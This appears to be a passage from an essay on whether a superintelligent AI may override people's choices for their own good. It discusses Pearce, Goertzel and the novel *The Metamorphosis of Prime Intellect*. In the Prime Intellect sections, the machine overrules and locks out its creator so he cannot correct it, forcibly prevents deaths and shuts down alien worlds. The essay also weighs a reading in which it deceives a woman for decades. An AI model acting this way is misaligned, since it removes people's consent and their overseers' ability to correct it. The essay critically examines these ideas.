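David Pearce is a British philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce (1995) argues that humans should use genetic engineering and nanotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. He expects this to take about a thousand years and predicts that people will be able to date exactly the last unpleasant experience on Earth, which may be a minor pain in some obscure sea creature.

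He blames most unhappiness on the "hedonic treadmill", the brain's tendency to return to its usual mood after good or bad fortune. Lottery winners and newlyweds soon feel much as they did before, so he thinks social reform alone can never bring lasting happiness. He would start with better mood-lifting drugs and later change human genes so that children inherit a much happier normal mood.

Pain also warns people of injury, and Pearce would use differences in pleasure instead. In an interview thirty years after the manifesto, published in *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness* (Raal, 2025), he suggested that if human feelings now run from −10 to +10, future feelings might run from +70 to +100, and a drop towards 70 would work as the warning. Renstrom (2018), in *It's the End of the World as We Know It*, doubts that a painless warning would be enough. She points out that people born unable to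 feel pain may not notice burns or broken bones, and cites Richard Dawkins's argument that evolution favours warnings animals can't overrule. Even if engineers solved this problem, Tomas would still refuse, because his grief isn't a warning about anything he could avoid.

### Value as a property of experience

Pearce believes there is a fact about whether Tomas would be better off, and he explains this by comparing value to the colour red. People can see red in a dream, when no light reaches their eyes, so he concludes that redness belongs to certain brain states rather than to tomatoes. Brains are part of the physical world, so the world objectively contains redness, even though redness depends on minds. Pearce argues that some experiences likewise have a valuable quality, which is as real as their colour. In principle, scientists could measure this quality and produce more of it, even in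 a brain in a vat.

He claims that people find happiness valuable unless they have some reason not to, so a much happier world would in practice contain much more value. This claim is weaker than equating value with happiness, which he calls "untenably simplistic".

Pearce considers the objection that people can value something that isn't valuable. He answers that it makes no sense to ask whether an experience that feels painful is really painful. This is convincing for pain, which is a matter of how something feels, but less so for value, since Tomas can know exactly how cheerful he would feel after the treatment and still ask whether that life would be better.

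Hitler is a harder case for the theory, because he sincerely found it valuable to persecute Jews. Pearce replies that Hitler was fighting monsters in his own mind, which he mistook for people in the world, and that his actions were wrong because of their effects. The effects explain why someone should have stopped him, but Pearce still has to count Hitler's satisfaction as valuable in itself.

The theory also gives some support to Tomas. If an experience is valuable when someone finds it valuable, his grief has value. Pearce can still say that Tomas's experiences would have far more value after the treatment, and a wiser agent might be able to measure the difference. That would establish the first two steps of the case for override, but it would not show that anyone may treat him by force.

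### Whether Pearce would compel anyone

An objector on Pearce's website argues that some people will always choose to be miserable, so nobody can abolish suffering without compulsion. Pearce replies in HedWeb's *Objections* that he advocates abolishing all *involuntary* suffering, but only predicts that the rest will disappear, because people will eventually be as unwilling to keep it as patients now are to have surgery without an anaesthetic.

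Pearce takes the case for compulsion seriously. Parents give foul-tasting medicine to unwilling children, and vets inject struggling animals with anaesthetic. A superintelligence might think that adult humans understand their own interests no better than toddlers or pets do. He asks whether it should let us go on hurting ourselves, and replies, "As libertarians, we must presumably answer yes."

He admits that this answer is hard to reconcile with utilitarianism, since a few unpleasant minutes are trivial compared with an eternity of bliss. But he argues that a utilitarian should reject compulsion too, because even a hint of it distresses most people and would turn them against the project. Suppose forced treatment would bring a million people like Tomas 100 units of happiness each, while the threat of it reduced the happiness of eight billion people by one unit each. The total gain would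 be 100 million units, and the total loss would be eight billion.

So Pearce would not compel Tomas. However, his utilitarian argument depends on how other people would react. It fails against an agent that could treat everyone on the same night without warning, because nobody would be distressed beforehand or capable of distress afterwards. To protect Tomas from such an agent, Pearce would have to rely on his libertarian answer, which he states but does not defend.

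In 2025 he still described his target as involuntary suffering, but two of his remarks to Raal about superintelligence are less reassuring. He imagined a godlike superintelligence that could feel everything from every point of view, and said that it would in effect pull every sentient being's hand out of the fire. But Tomas wants to go on grieving. A superintelligence that really shared his point of view would feel that wish as well as his grief, so it would have a reason to treat him only if it gave the pain more weight than the wish.

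The other remark follows from Pearce's negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering has moral value. Discussing the painless destruction of the world, he said he would press a hypothetical off-switch for all suffering. In practice, however, he wants the law to uphold the sanctity of life and thinks everyone should feel safe. Pressing the switch would kill billions of people who want to live, sacrificing the happy ones to end the suffering of others.

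Negative utilitarianism also gives an agent little reason to save Agnes. Pearce writes that there is nothing inherently wrong with not existing, so under his ethics a painless death would not wrong her. He would worry more about the aches and illnesses of her old age.

### People who are not yet born

Nobody can ask an unborn child whether she would like to be able to suffer. Pearce expects parents to choose some of their children's genes, and he argues that passing on the capacity for misery will then be a moral choice instead of bad luck. He told Raal that nobody is morally entitled to bring more involuntary suffering into the world. He does not think persuading people to remain childless would work, because those who agreed would leave no descendants and everyone else would keep having children.

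Giving a child a happy temperament does not override her, since she has not yet decided anything, and all parents pass on some temperament. But it may limit what she can decide later. If her husband dies, she may be unable to grieve as Tomas does, even if she wants to. Pearce hopes that such people will not be curious about suffering, because they would be "in no position to make an informed choice" about trying it. By the same standard, Tomas could not make an informed choice to *accept* the treatment, since he has never experienced lifelong bliss.

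Pearce also predicts that people may one day outlaw the deliberate re-creation of today's ordinary states of mind as "cruel and immoral". A law against creating *other* people in such states would be consistent with his concern about involuntary suffering, but a law that stopped an adult from returning to them herself would not.

Renstrom accuses Pearce and his allies of assuming that nobody wants suffering and that scientists have the right to alter sentient beings. She quotes the Savage in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, who claims "the right to be unhappy". Pearce grants living adults that right. Her objection is stronger for children, who would never get to claim it. Pearce can reply that parents who leave their children's genes alone have also made the decision for them.

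### Why Goertzel adds growth and choice

If engineers can produce value in a vat, they need not produce it in Tomas. An agent that aimed only to maximize total value might do better to remove him and use the same resources to make somebody happier. The artificial intelligence researcher Ben Goertzel addressed this problem the same year Yudkowsky published his theory.

In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) asks which values should guide the universe after a "Transcension", by which he means a fundamental change in the nature of life and mind brought about by technology, whether quickly or slowly. He rejects the simplest answer, maximising happiness, because the happiest possible universe might consist of a single enormous wave of pleasure, with no life, intelligence or anything else we know. He calls this the problem of the "universal orgasm".

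He therefore adds growth, an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. An unchanging scream of ecstasy contains no growth. But an agent that valued only joy and growth could still painlessly annihilate unhappy or unproductive minds and replace them with better ones. Humans are far from being as happy as possible, and Goertzel writes that we are "basically begging to be transcended". Tomas would be at risk because he is unhappy, and Agnes because an old woman who wants only an ordinary lifespan will probably not create many new patterns.

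Goertzel's third value is choice, meaning that sentient beings should be allowed to choose their own destiny, even if they prefer unhappiness or stagnation to happiness and growth. An agent that values choice has a reason to help an unhappy mind instead of dissolving it. Goertzel calls the combination of the three values Voluntary Joyous Growth.

However, Goertzel adds that free choice for everyone is "not an absolute commandment". Choice is one of three quantities, and an agent that cannot maximise all three must trade some of one for more of another. People's wishes also conflict, and when they do, he would side with the person whose choice leads to greater happiness and growth in the universe.

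This rule for conflicts could apply to Tomas even though his refusal leaves everyone else free to do as they like. Suppose his daughter wants the agent to treat him. If her wish counts, they are in conflict, and the rule favours her because the treatment would make him happier. Like Yudkowsky's combined volition, Goertzel's principle would protect Tomas only if it discounted other people's wishes about his life.

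### Putting choice first

Goertzel also considers a principle he calls Joyous Growth Biased Voluntarism. It lets minds have what they choose wherever possible, and uses joy and growth only to settle conflicts between them. He developed it from a rule that Rafal Smigrodzki proposed on an internet mailing list: "Find rules that will be accepted." Only beings with wills of their own can accept a rule, so Smigrodzki's proposal already makes choice central. Goertzel noticed that people often, out of ignorance or self-deception, accept rules that are bad for them, so he added that their knowledge, intelligence and self-awareness should increase.

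Goertzel nevertheless prefers the weighted version, Voluntary Joyous Growth, for its "greater flexibility", and he suspects it is closer to the way the universe works. He also sees a drawback in putting choice first. Suppose every mind in the universe decides to live alone in a simulated world, playing video games. Their choices never conflict, so joy and growth are never considered, and the players may make themselves unhappy and refuse to develop for ever.

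Here flexibility means being able to give the players something other than what they chose. An agent that puts choice first could still try to persuade them, so the weighted principle leads to a different result only if it sometimes allows the agent to overrule players who harm nobody else. Agnes and Tomas are in the same position as the players, so the flexibility Goertzel likes is a danger to them.

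Goertzel writes that even if superhuman machines had a better use for the matter and energy that humans take up, people's choices would still be "respected and figured into the equation". These are two different promises, because respecting Agnes's choice means leaving her alone, while only figuring it into an equation allows it to be outweighed.

### A worked example

Goertzel gives no numbers, so the scores below are invented. They rate two ways of treating Agnes for joy, growth and choice.

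| | Joy | Growth | Choice | Total with equal weights | Total with choice counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let her age and die | 2 | 1 | 10 | 13 | 23 |
| Override her | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 | 14 |

With equal weights, overriding her scores 14 and letting her die scores 13, so the agent overrides her. If choice counts double, letting her die scores 23 and overriding her still scores 14, so the agent leaves her alone. If choice has a weight of w, letting her die scores 3 + 10w, which exceeds 14 when w is above 1.1. An agent that puts choice first would not add up the scores. It would let her decision stand because it conflicts with nobody else's.

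No fixed weight on choice protects Agnes in every case. If the treatment gave her ten times as much joy and growth, overriding her would score 140, and choice would need a weight above 13.7 to protect her. An even longer life would require an even larger weight, unless the agent also counted the harm of keeping her alive against her will for all that time.

An advocate of override could also object that zero is too low a score for choice, because Agnes would still make most of her own decisions after the treatment. If the score rose to 4, overriding her would win by 18 to 13 with equal weights, and choice would need a weight above 1.83 to reverse the result.

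The scores count only what happens to Agnes, but Goertzel is concerned with the universe as a whole. Suppose a new person would use the resources she left behind and add 8 points of joy and 6 of growth. Letting her die would then score 27 with equal weights, and the agent would respect her decision. But part of its reason would be that somebody else could make better use of her place, and that reason would count against her if she ever asked to live longer.

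### Who sets the weights

Counting choice twice has the same effect as scoring it out of 20 instead of 10. Pleasures, new patterns and decisions have no natural common unit, so whoever designs the scale decides much of the result.

Goertzel hopes a broad group of people will choose the principle, and he opposes leaving it to one person or a tiny research team. He is not sure that the American-style democratic process favoured by Bill Hibbard, Yudkowsky's critic, would be best. But the group could settle on equal weights under any procedure, and Agnes would then lose by one point. If each person set the weights for decisions about their own life, Agnes would give choice enough weight to win, which in practice would be much the same as putting choice first.

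A similar problem arises over whether to have a Transcension at all. Fewer people would oppose it if everybody could go on living on Earth as they do now, but Goertzel doubts that anyone can guarantee this. He sees three options: lie about the guarantee, persuade people that the risk is worth taking, or go ahead against most people's will. He favours persuasion because it respects free choice, and he hopes that education will win over the majority. The minority would still have to live with the result, whatever weight the new machines gave to choice.

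Goertzel's less favoured plan might protect Agnes better. He imagines a machine, which he jokingly calls "AI Big Brother", that would keep human life roughly as it is and prevent people from developing dangerous technologies. It could value free will at least as much as happiness and interfere only with choices that might threaten humanity's survival, which Agnes's refusal does not. However, Goertzel accepts that in extreme cases such a machine might alter the brains of researchers determined to start a Transcension.

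### Values as attractors

Goertzel does not think reason alone can establish his three values. Reasoning draws conclusions from premises, and in ethics people must eventually choose some premises without further argument. But he thinks some choices reflect more than personal taste, because they are "attractors" of the universe.

An attractor is a pattern that a changing system tends to reach from many starting points, as a marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom. Goertzel calls a pattern a universal attractor if it tends to appear in many complex systems. He argues that growth is one because new patterns generate more new patterns. Evolution has produced beings with stronger wills, and these survive and produce others like themselves. If humans are capable of deeper joy than pigs or trilobites, evolution has also moved towards joy. He adds that a moderate amount of compassion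 is an attractor, since members of a small tribe do better when they keep each other alive.

If Goertzel is right, the recurrence of these patterns is an objective fact, but that doesn't make them morally right. He accepts that they are not logically correct, and says only that they "follow from the universe" in a sense. He then proposes that, all else being equal, an ethical principle is better if it is in harmony with the universe. This is another premise, which someone could reject without misunderstanding any fact about evolution.

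One of Goertzel's own examples also counts against this argument. He thinks a machine that seized all the computing power in the universe might be an attractor too, because a lust for power is simple and abstract enough to survive as the machine redesigns itself. He expects few machines to start out on that path, but if most did, nobody would conclude that seizing everything was good.

The idea is more useful as a prediction. Goertzel expects abstract values to survive in a machine that keeps rewriting itself, but specific rules such as "Don't kill humans" will probably disappear. He wants researchers to test this on simple self-modifying systems. If he is right, Agnes cannot rely on a specific rule that lets people refuse treatment. She has to hope that a greatly changed machine will still define "choice" to include her refusal.

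He admits that joy, growth and choice suit modern urban America better than many other cultures, and that he is projecting his own culture onto the future. He replies that America and similar societies are doing most of the work towards a Transcension, so it may make sense for them to hold the philosophy best suited to bringing one about. This might explain why these values would spread, but it gives other people no reason to accept them.

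Whether Pearce's or Goertzel's theory permits overriding a person's choice depends much more on the role it gives to choice than on whether it treats value as objective. Pearce would leave a competent adult free to suffer, even though he makes the stronger claim about objective value. Goertzel, whose claim is weaker, allows other values to outweigh a person's choice.

### A good death

The appeal to the universe could even support Agnes's decision. Goertzel complains that Yudkowsky's wish to preserve humane values goes against nature, in which the old gives way to the new when its time comes. He then recalls Friedrich Nietzsche, who thought most deaths were pathetic because people do not know when or how to die, and that a mature mind would choose its time and make its death as beautiful as its life.

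Goertzel applies this to the whole human species, which might recognise that it had made itself obsolete and decide to end gracefully. He says he is being intentionally outrageous and does not want this to happen. His principle would not support extinguishing anyone without their permission, although he thinks it would be compassionate to let a species annihilate itself if it wanted to. But a species does not give permission as a person does, because if nine-tenths of humanity voted to die, the other tenth would not have agreed.

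Nietzsche's ideal would be dangerous advice for someone in a suicidal crisis, who may be unable to judge whether their time has come. It does not quite fit Agnes either, since she is not choosing a moment to die or trying to make her death beautiful. Still, under this ideal a wise person could accept death, which Burch and den Otter found hard to believe.

### Goertzel's later versions

Goertzel restated the three values in 2009 in *Joy, Growth and Choice*, part of a manifesto for a philosophy he called Cosmism. He now described joy as the feeling of increasing unity, and added that growth should expand and improve old patterns as well as produce new ones. He also argued that joy and growth could exist in a universe without individuals, but that "choice requires individual minds". This is a better defence against replacement than the one he gave in 2004, because an agent that values choice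 has to value the individuals who make the choices. This argument leaves open how much weight their choices should have.

In *Joy, Growth and Choice (revisited, hopefully clarified)* (2011), Goertzel admitted that he had never had a really clear explanation of why he had picked these three. He defined growth as the change from present possibility into future actuality, as when a seed becomes a plant, and choice as the change from future possibility into present actuality, when only some possible events happen. By this definition, human free will is only one form of choice, and a seed's interactions with its surroundings are another, because they determine which of many possible ways it grows.

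The new definition is neater, but it protects Agnes less. If choice is any process that selects one possibility out of many, the agent also makes a choice when it treats her in her sleep. Goertzel's third value protects her only if it means that Agnes makes the choices about her own life.

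## Novels in which a machine decides for everyone

Yudkowsky and Goertzel discussed which principles a superintelligence should follow, but they wrote little about what life under one might be like after a few centuries. Some novelists have imagined that life. A novel can serve as a long thought experiment, applying one rule to many cases and turning up results that the rule's designer overlooked. These results are not evidence of what would happen, because the author decides whether a character is miserable after six hundred years, but readers can ask whether they follow from the rule.

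Roger Williams wrote the novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in 1994 and published it online in 2002. In it, a machine that can do almost anything has a rule against letting people come to harm.

### Consent ranked below life

A computer scientist called Lawrence builds Prime Intellect and gives it the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. Under the First Law, a robot may not harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The other two require it to obey humans and protect itself, but the First Law takes priority over both.

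Lawrence is the first person the machine overrules. After a man fires a rifle at one of his television appearances, Lawrence wants to go back on stage for the publicity. The machine refuses to appear on the monitor if he does, even when he threatens to make it an order. He is annoyed but proud, and decides not to edit the refusal out of its memory. At this stage the machine can only decline to take part, as any colleague might.

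Soon the machine learns to control matter at a distance. In a nearby hospital, a nurse gives too much morphine to Caroline Hubert, who is 106 and dying of cancer, and her heart stops. The machine restarts it, then removes the drug and the tumours. A soft paternalist could accept this as emergency treatment. The machine then learns from a medical encyclopaedia that Caroline is simply old, and that the same thing will happen to everyone unless something stops it. Because the machine may not allow harm through inaction, this amounts to an instruction to end ageing.

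Lawrence tries to write consent into the First Law. The machine accepts rules against reading people's minds and against altering people without their permission, but it treats breaking them as a second-degree violation, less serious than directly causing death. It rejects a wider rule against using technology to change a person's surroundings without permission, because that conflicts with what the First Law is already making it do. Williams's machine values consent but sets it aside whenever a life is at stake, unlike Yudkowsky's Sysop, which would have needed consent before altering anyone.

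### The Death Contract

By the time the story opens, almost six hundred years later, everyone lives in Cyberspace, a simulated world that the machine runs. It has fourteen trillion inhabitants, and none of them can die. They can have nearly anything they ask for if everyone else affected agrees. They can even age, though most people keep their bodies at a comfortable age. Caroline lets hers reach its late thirties and then has it restored to sixteen, partly to remind herself that nobody asked her the first time. Agnes could grow old in Cyberspace too, but she could not die.

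People can make a Death Contract, which tells the machine to ignore them for a fixed time, even if they change their minds and call for help. But when they are about to die, the First Law overrides the contract and the machine restores them. Those who do this as a sport call themselves Death Jockeys, and Caroline is their champion. Williams writes that she once found a gap in the rule and was dead for fifty-six hours before the machine managed to bring her back and then closed the gap.

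Any agent that always prevents Agnes from dying leaves her no way out, however intelligent or kind it is. A right to die would solve this problem, and the machine could still rescue people from accidents and protect anyone in a suicidal crisis until the crisis passed.

A right to leave would not be enough if it only let people get away from each other. The inhabitants of Cyberspace can already do that. Caroline lives in an empty white space and Lawrence has a planet to himself, but the machine runs both.

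### Life without stakes

Caroline mainly complains that nothing matters in Cyberspace. She has her tattoos done by hand, which hurts, and she exercises instead of asking for a stronger body, but she knows the machine could produce the same results on request.

In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, an essay about the novel, Williams explains her unhappiness by arguing that happiness is a state while life is a process. He says people enjoy solving a puzzle because it changes them. He had known blackjack card counters so skilled that they were bored while winning or losing tens of thousands of dollars an hour.

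Override causes only part of this. Even if everybody had agreed to enter Cyberspace, they could still wish their tattoos away, so most of the problem comes from having everything on request. The ban on dying does remove the risk of death, which Caroline misses. But a right to die would not restore that risk, because she would die only if she chose to. She would need a right to refuse rescue, in the form of a Death Contract that the machine honoured to the end. People who wanted danger could then have it, and everybody else could stay safe.

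The card counters are also a special case, because Williams says that blackjack is simple enough to master completely, which is hardly true of music or of bringing up a child. People who cannot die can still lose a friend's respect. In the opening chapter, a young man who has spent two years designing an ordeal for Death Jockeys sulks when Caroline tells him it is no good, so he evidently still cares about something. Most inhabitants do not share Caroline's dislike of the machine, and many worship it.

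### One judge of harm

Prime Intellect decides when to intervene by calculating an "Action Potential" under each law:

Action Potential = impact of acting ÷ impact of not acting

The machine must act when the result falls below 1. When someone under a Death Contract changes her mind, the result falls to about 1.06, so the machine only just leaves her alone. The figure was once 1.12. Then an open-ended contract ended with a woman having the pleasure centres of her brain stimulated permanently, after which she never again noticed the world, and the figure dropped to 0.99. The machine began to insist on time limits, which raised the figure to 1.06. Lawrence is exempt because the machine puts him in a category of his own.

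One woman's misfortune therefore changed what trillions of people could agree to. A patient who thinks her doctor has misjudged a risk can ask for a second opinion, but nobody in Cyberspace can, because a single machine enforces the rules for everyone. A doctor who treated Agnes in her sleep would wrong her, but other people could still find a different doctor. Better rules would make the machine's mistakes less frequent, but people would still have nobody else to turn to. In his essay, Williams doubts that even such a powerful machine could avoid all mistakes, and he mentions another of his stories, in which perfectly friendly machines accidentally let the human race die out. A right to leave would help only if people could get beyond the machine's reach.

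Some of the worst results do come from the crude rule. Lawrence defined "human" in a way that excludes aliens, and the machine has shut down four hundred inhabited worlds because their inhabitants might one day threaten people. A better definition would have saved them. The machine gives the aliens' good no weight, so it isn't overriding them for their own good.

### How Caroline changes its mind

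Lawrence can't correct any of this. The machine locked him out of its controls while it was treating Caroline, and he can now read some of its internal figures but not change them. He has failed to persuade it to revive the aliens. Caroline's resentment at being made young without her permission has had no effect either.

She succeeds by arguing about death instead of consent. Lawrence tells her that the machine has no firm definition of a human being. It regards a human, roughly, as something that began in a human body and still has desires for it to satisfy. It isn't sure whether people lost in permanent pleasure still qualify. If they don't, it has in effect let them die, and the Change, as people call the move to Cyberspace, is to blame. Williams has Lawrence display the Action Potential for reversing the Change while Caroline talks:

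| What happens | Action Potential |
|---|---|
| Before she begins | 4.6 |
| Caroline says she has not considered herself human since the Change | 3.8 |
| She says some people might become human again, but not those lost in permanent pleasure | 3.2 |
| She says that nobody ever returns from that state, and that more people will enter it | 2.8 |
| She says that everybody will enter it eventually | 1.4 |
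| She concludes that the Change will cause more deaths than it prevented | 1.12 |
| Lawrence agrees with her | 1.002 |
| Lawrence asks the machine to start stimulating his own pleasure centre | 0.999 |

Caroline's prediction that everyone will succumb depends on how the risk changes over time. If each person had a 1 per cent chance of succumbing in every century, half would have succumbed after about 6,900 years, and nearly all would in the end. But if the risk started at 1 per cent and halved every century, perhaps because the people who remained were good at resisting, about 98 per cent would never succumb. Caroline gives no reason to expect the risk to stay constant. The machine cannot examine people's minds to find out, because Lawrence forbade it.

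So Prime Intellect can respond to a doubtful forecast but not to a fair complaint about consent, mostly because its rules give much more weight to preventing deaths than to getting permission. But a wiser ruler might be nearly as hard to correct if it treated every refusal as a mistake to be explained. A right to die would help even the people who never used it, because the ruler could learn something from how many people chose to die and the reasons they gave. Prime Intellect loses that evidence by keeping everyone alive.

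### The end of Cyberspace

When the figure falls below 1, Cyberspace collapses. Caroline and Lawrence wake up young and apparently mortal on an Earth with no buildings and, as far as they can tell, no other people. Lawrence had warned her that the machine lacked the resources to undo the Change and that everything might stop for ever. Now he sobs that he has killed them all.

If he is right, what they did was far worse than what the machine did to Caroline. They ended the lives of trillions of people, most of whom were content, without asking any of them. Caroline's right to refuse immortality for herself did not entitle her to refuse it for everyone else. If the machine had let her leave or die, she would have had much less reason to destroy it.

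She goes on making decisions for other people. She and Lawrence start a community, and she keeps metalworking, gunpowder and even the bow and arrow from their descendants, hoping to delay the day when one of them kills another. She knows some will die because they have to hunt at close range. Lawrence never approves of the plan but goes along with it.

Seventy-three years after the collapse, Caroline is dying of old age and tells her daughter that it would be wrong to fight it. She calls immortality "the worst thing ever". Yet in her last moments, Williams has her think that she would accept if the hot spring could make her young again, because her people need her. She had hated endless life when she had no purpose. She dies without knowing whether her plan for her people was right, so the ending favours death less firmly than her words to her daughter suggest.

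### A reading that favours the machine

In his later essay, Williams blames Prime Intellect's crude goals, which serve people's immediate desires without any deeper ethical system, and says Lawrence's real failure was building a machine he could not repair. But he also suggests a kinder interpretation, in which Caroline and Lawrence might wake up in Cyberspace in a ninth chapter that he never wrote. The empty Earth would then be the machine's attempt to give them the uncertain life they needed, after it had learned not to rely entirely on what people think they need. *So what happend to the Transmigration?* describes a planned sequel that starts from the assumption that everybody wakes up there, though Williams adds that "it won't be quite that simple".

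If nobody really died in the collapse, the machine looks much better, but it also deceived Caroline for seventy-three years, letting her mourn Lawrence and accept her own death without telling her that neither death was final. Williams expects that she would be furious and considers "a controlled forgetting" as one remedy. Like den Otter's plan to engineer satisfaction in the people he revived, this would remove her objection without answering it. The machine could have asked her beforehand whether she wanted to live a life that seemed mortal and forget that it wasn't. If she had agreed, as she might well have, it would not have been overriding her.

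### A refuge that the ruler can close

In Damien Broderick's novel *Transcension* (2002), a machine called the Aleph rules in a less obviously crude way. It governs a peaceful society that does not treat people as adults until they are thirty. Those who prefer religious faith to advanced technology live apart in the Valley of the God of One's Choice. In the end the Aleph uploads all humans, partly to keep them safe. Insofar as it acts for their safety, it overrides the choice of anyone who would have refused.

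The valley seems to provide what Caroline lacked, a way to live without the technology that everybody else uses, but its people have this only for as long as the machine allows it. When it decides that everyone must be uploaded, their choice to live apart no longer protects them. The same loss of exit could happen under any ruler that permits a refuge but reserves the power to close it for the residents' own good, even without a badly written law like Lawrence's.

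A right to die would do little for a farmer in the valley who wants to go on farming. If he also believes an upload would only be a copy of him, he would see the machine's offer as a choice between two ways of dying. He would need a right to stay where he is, and the machine would have to respect it even when it judged the valley unsafe.
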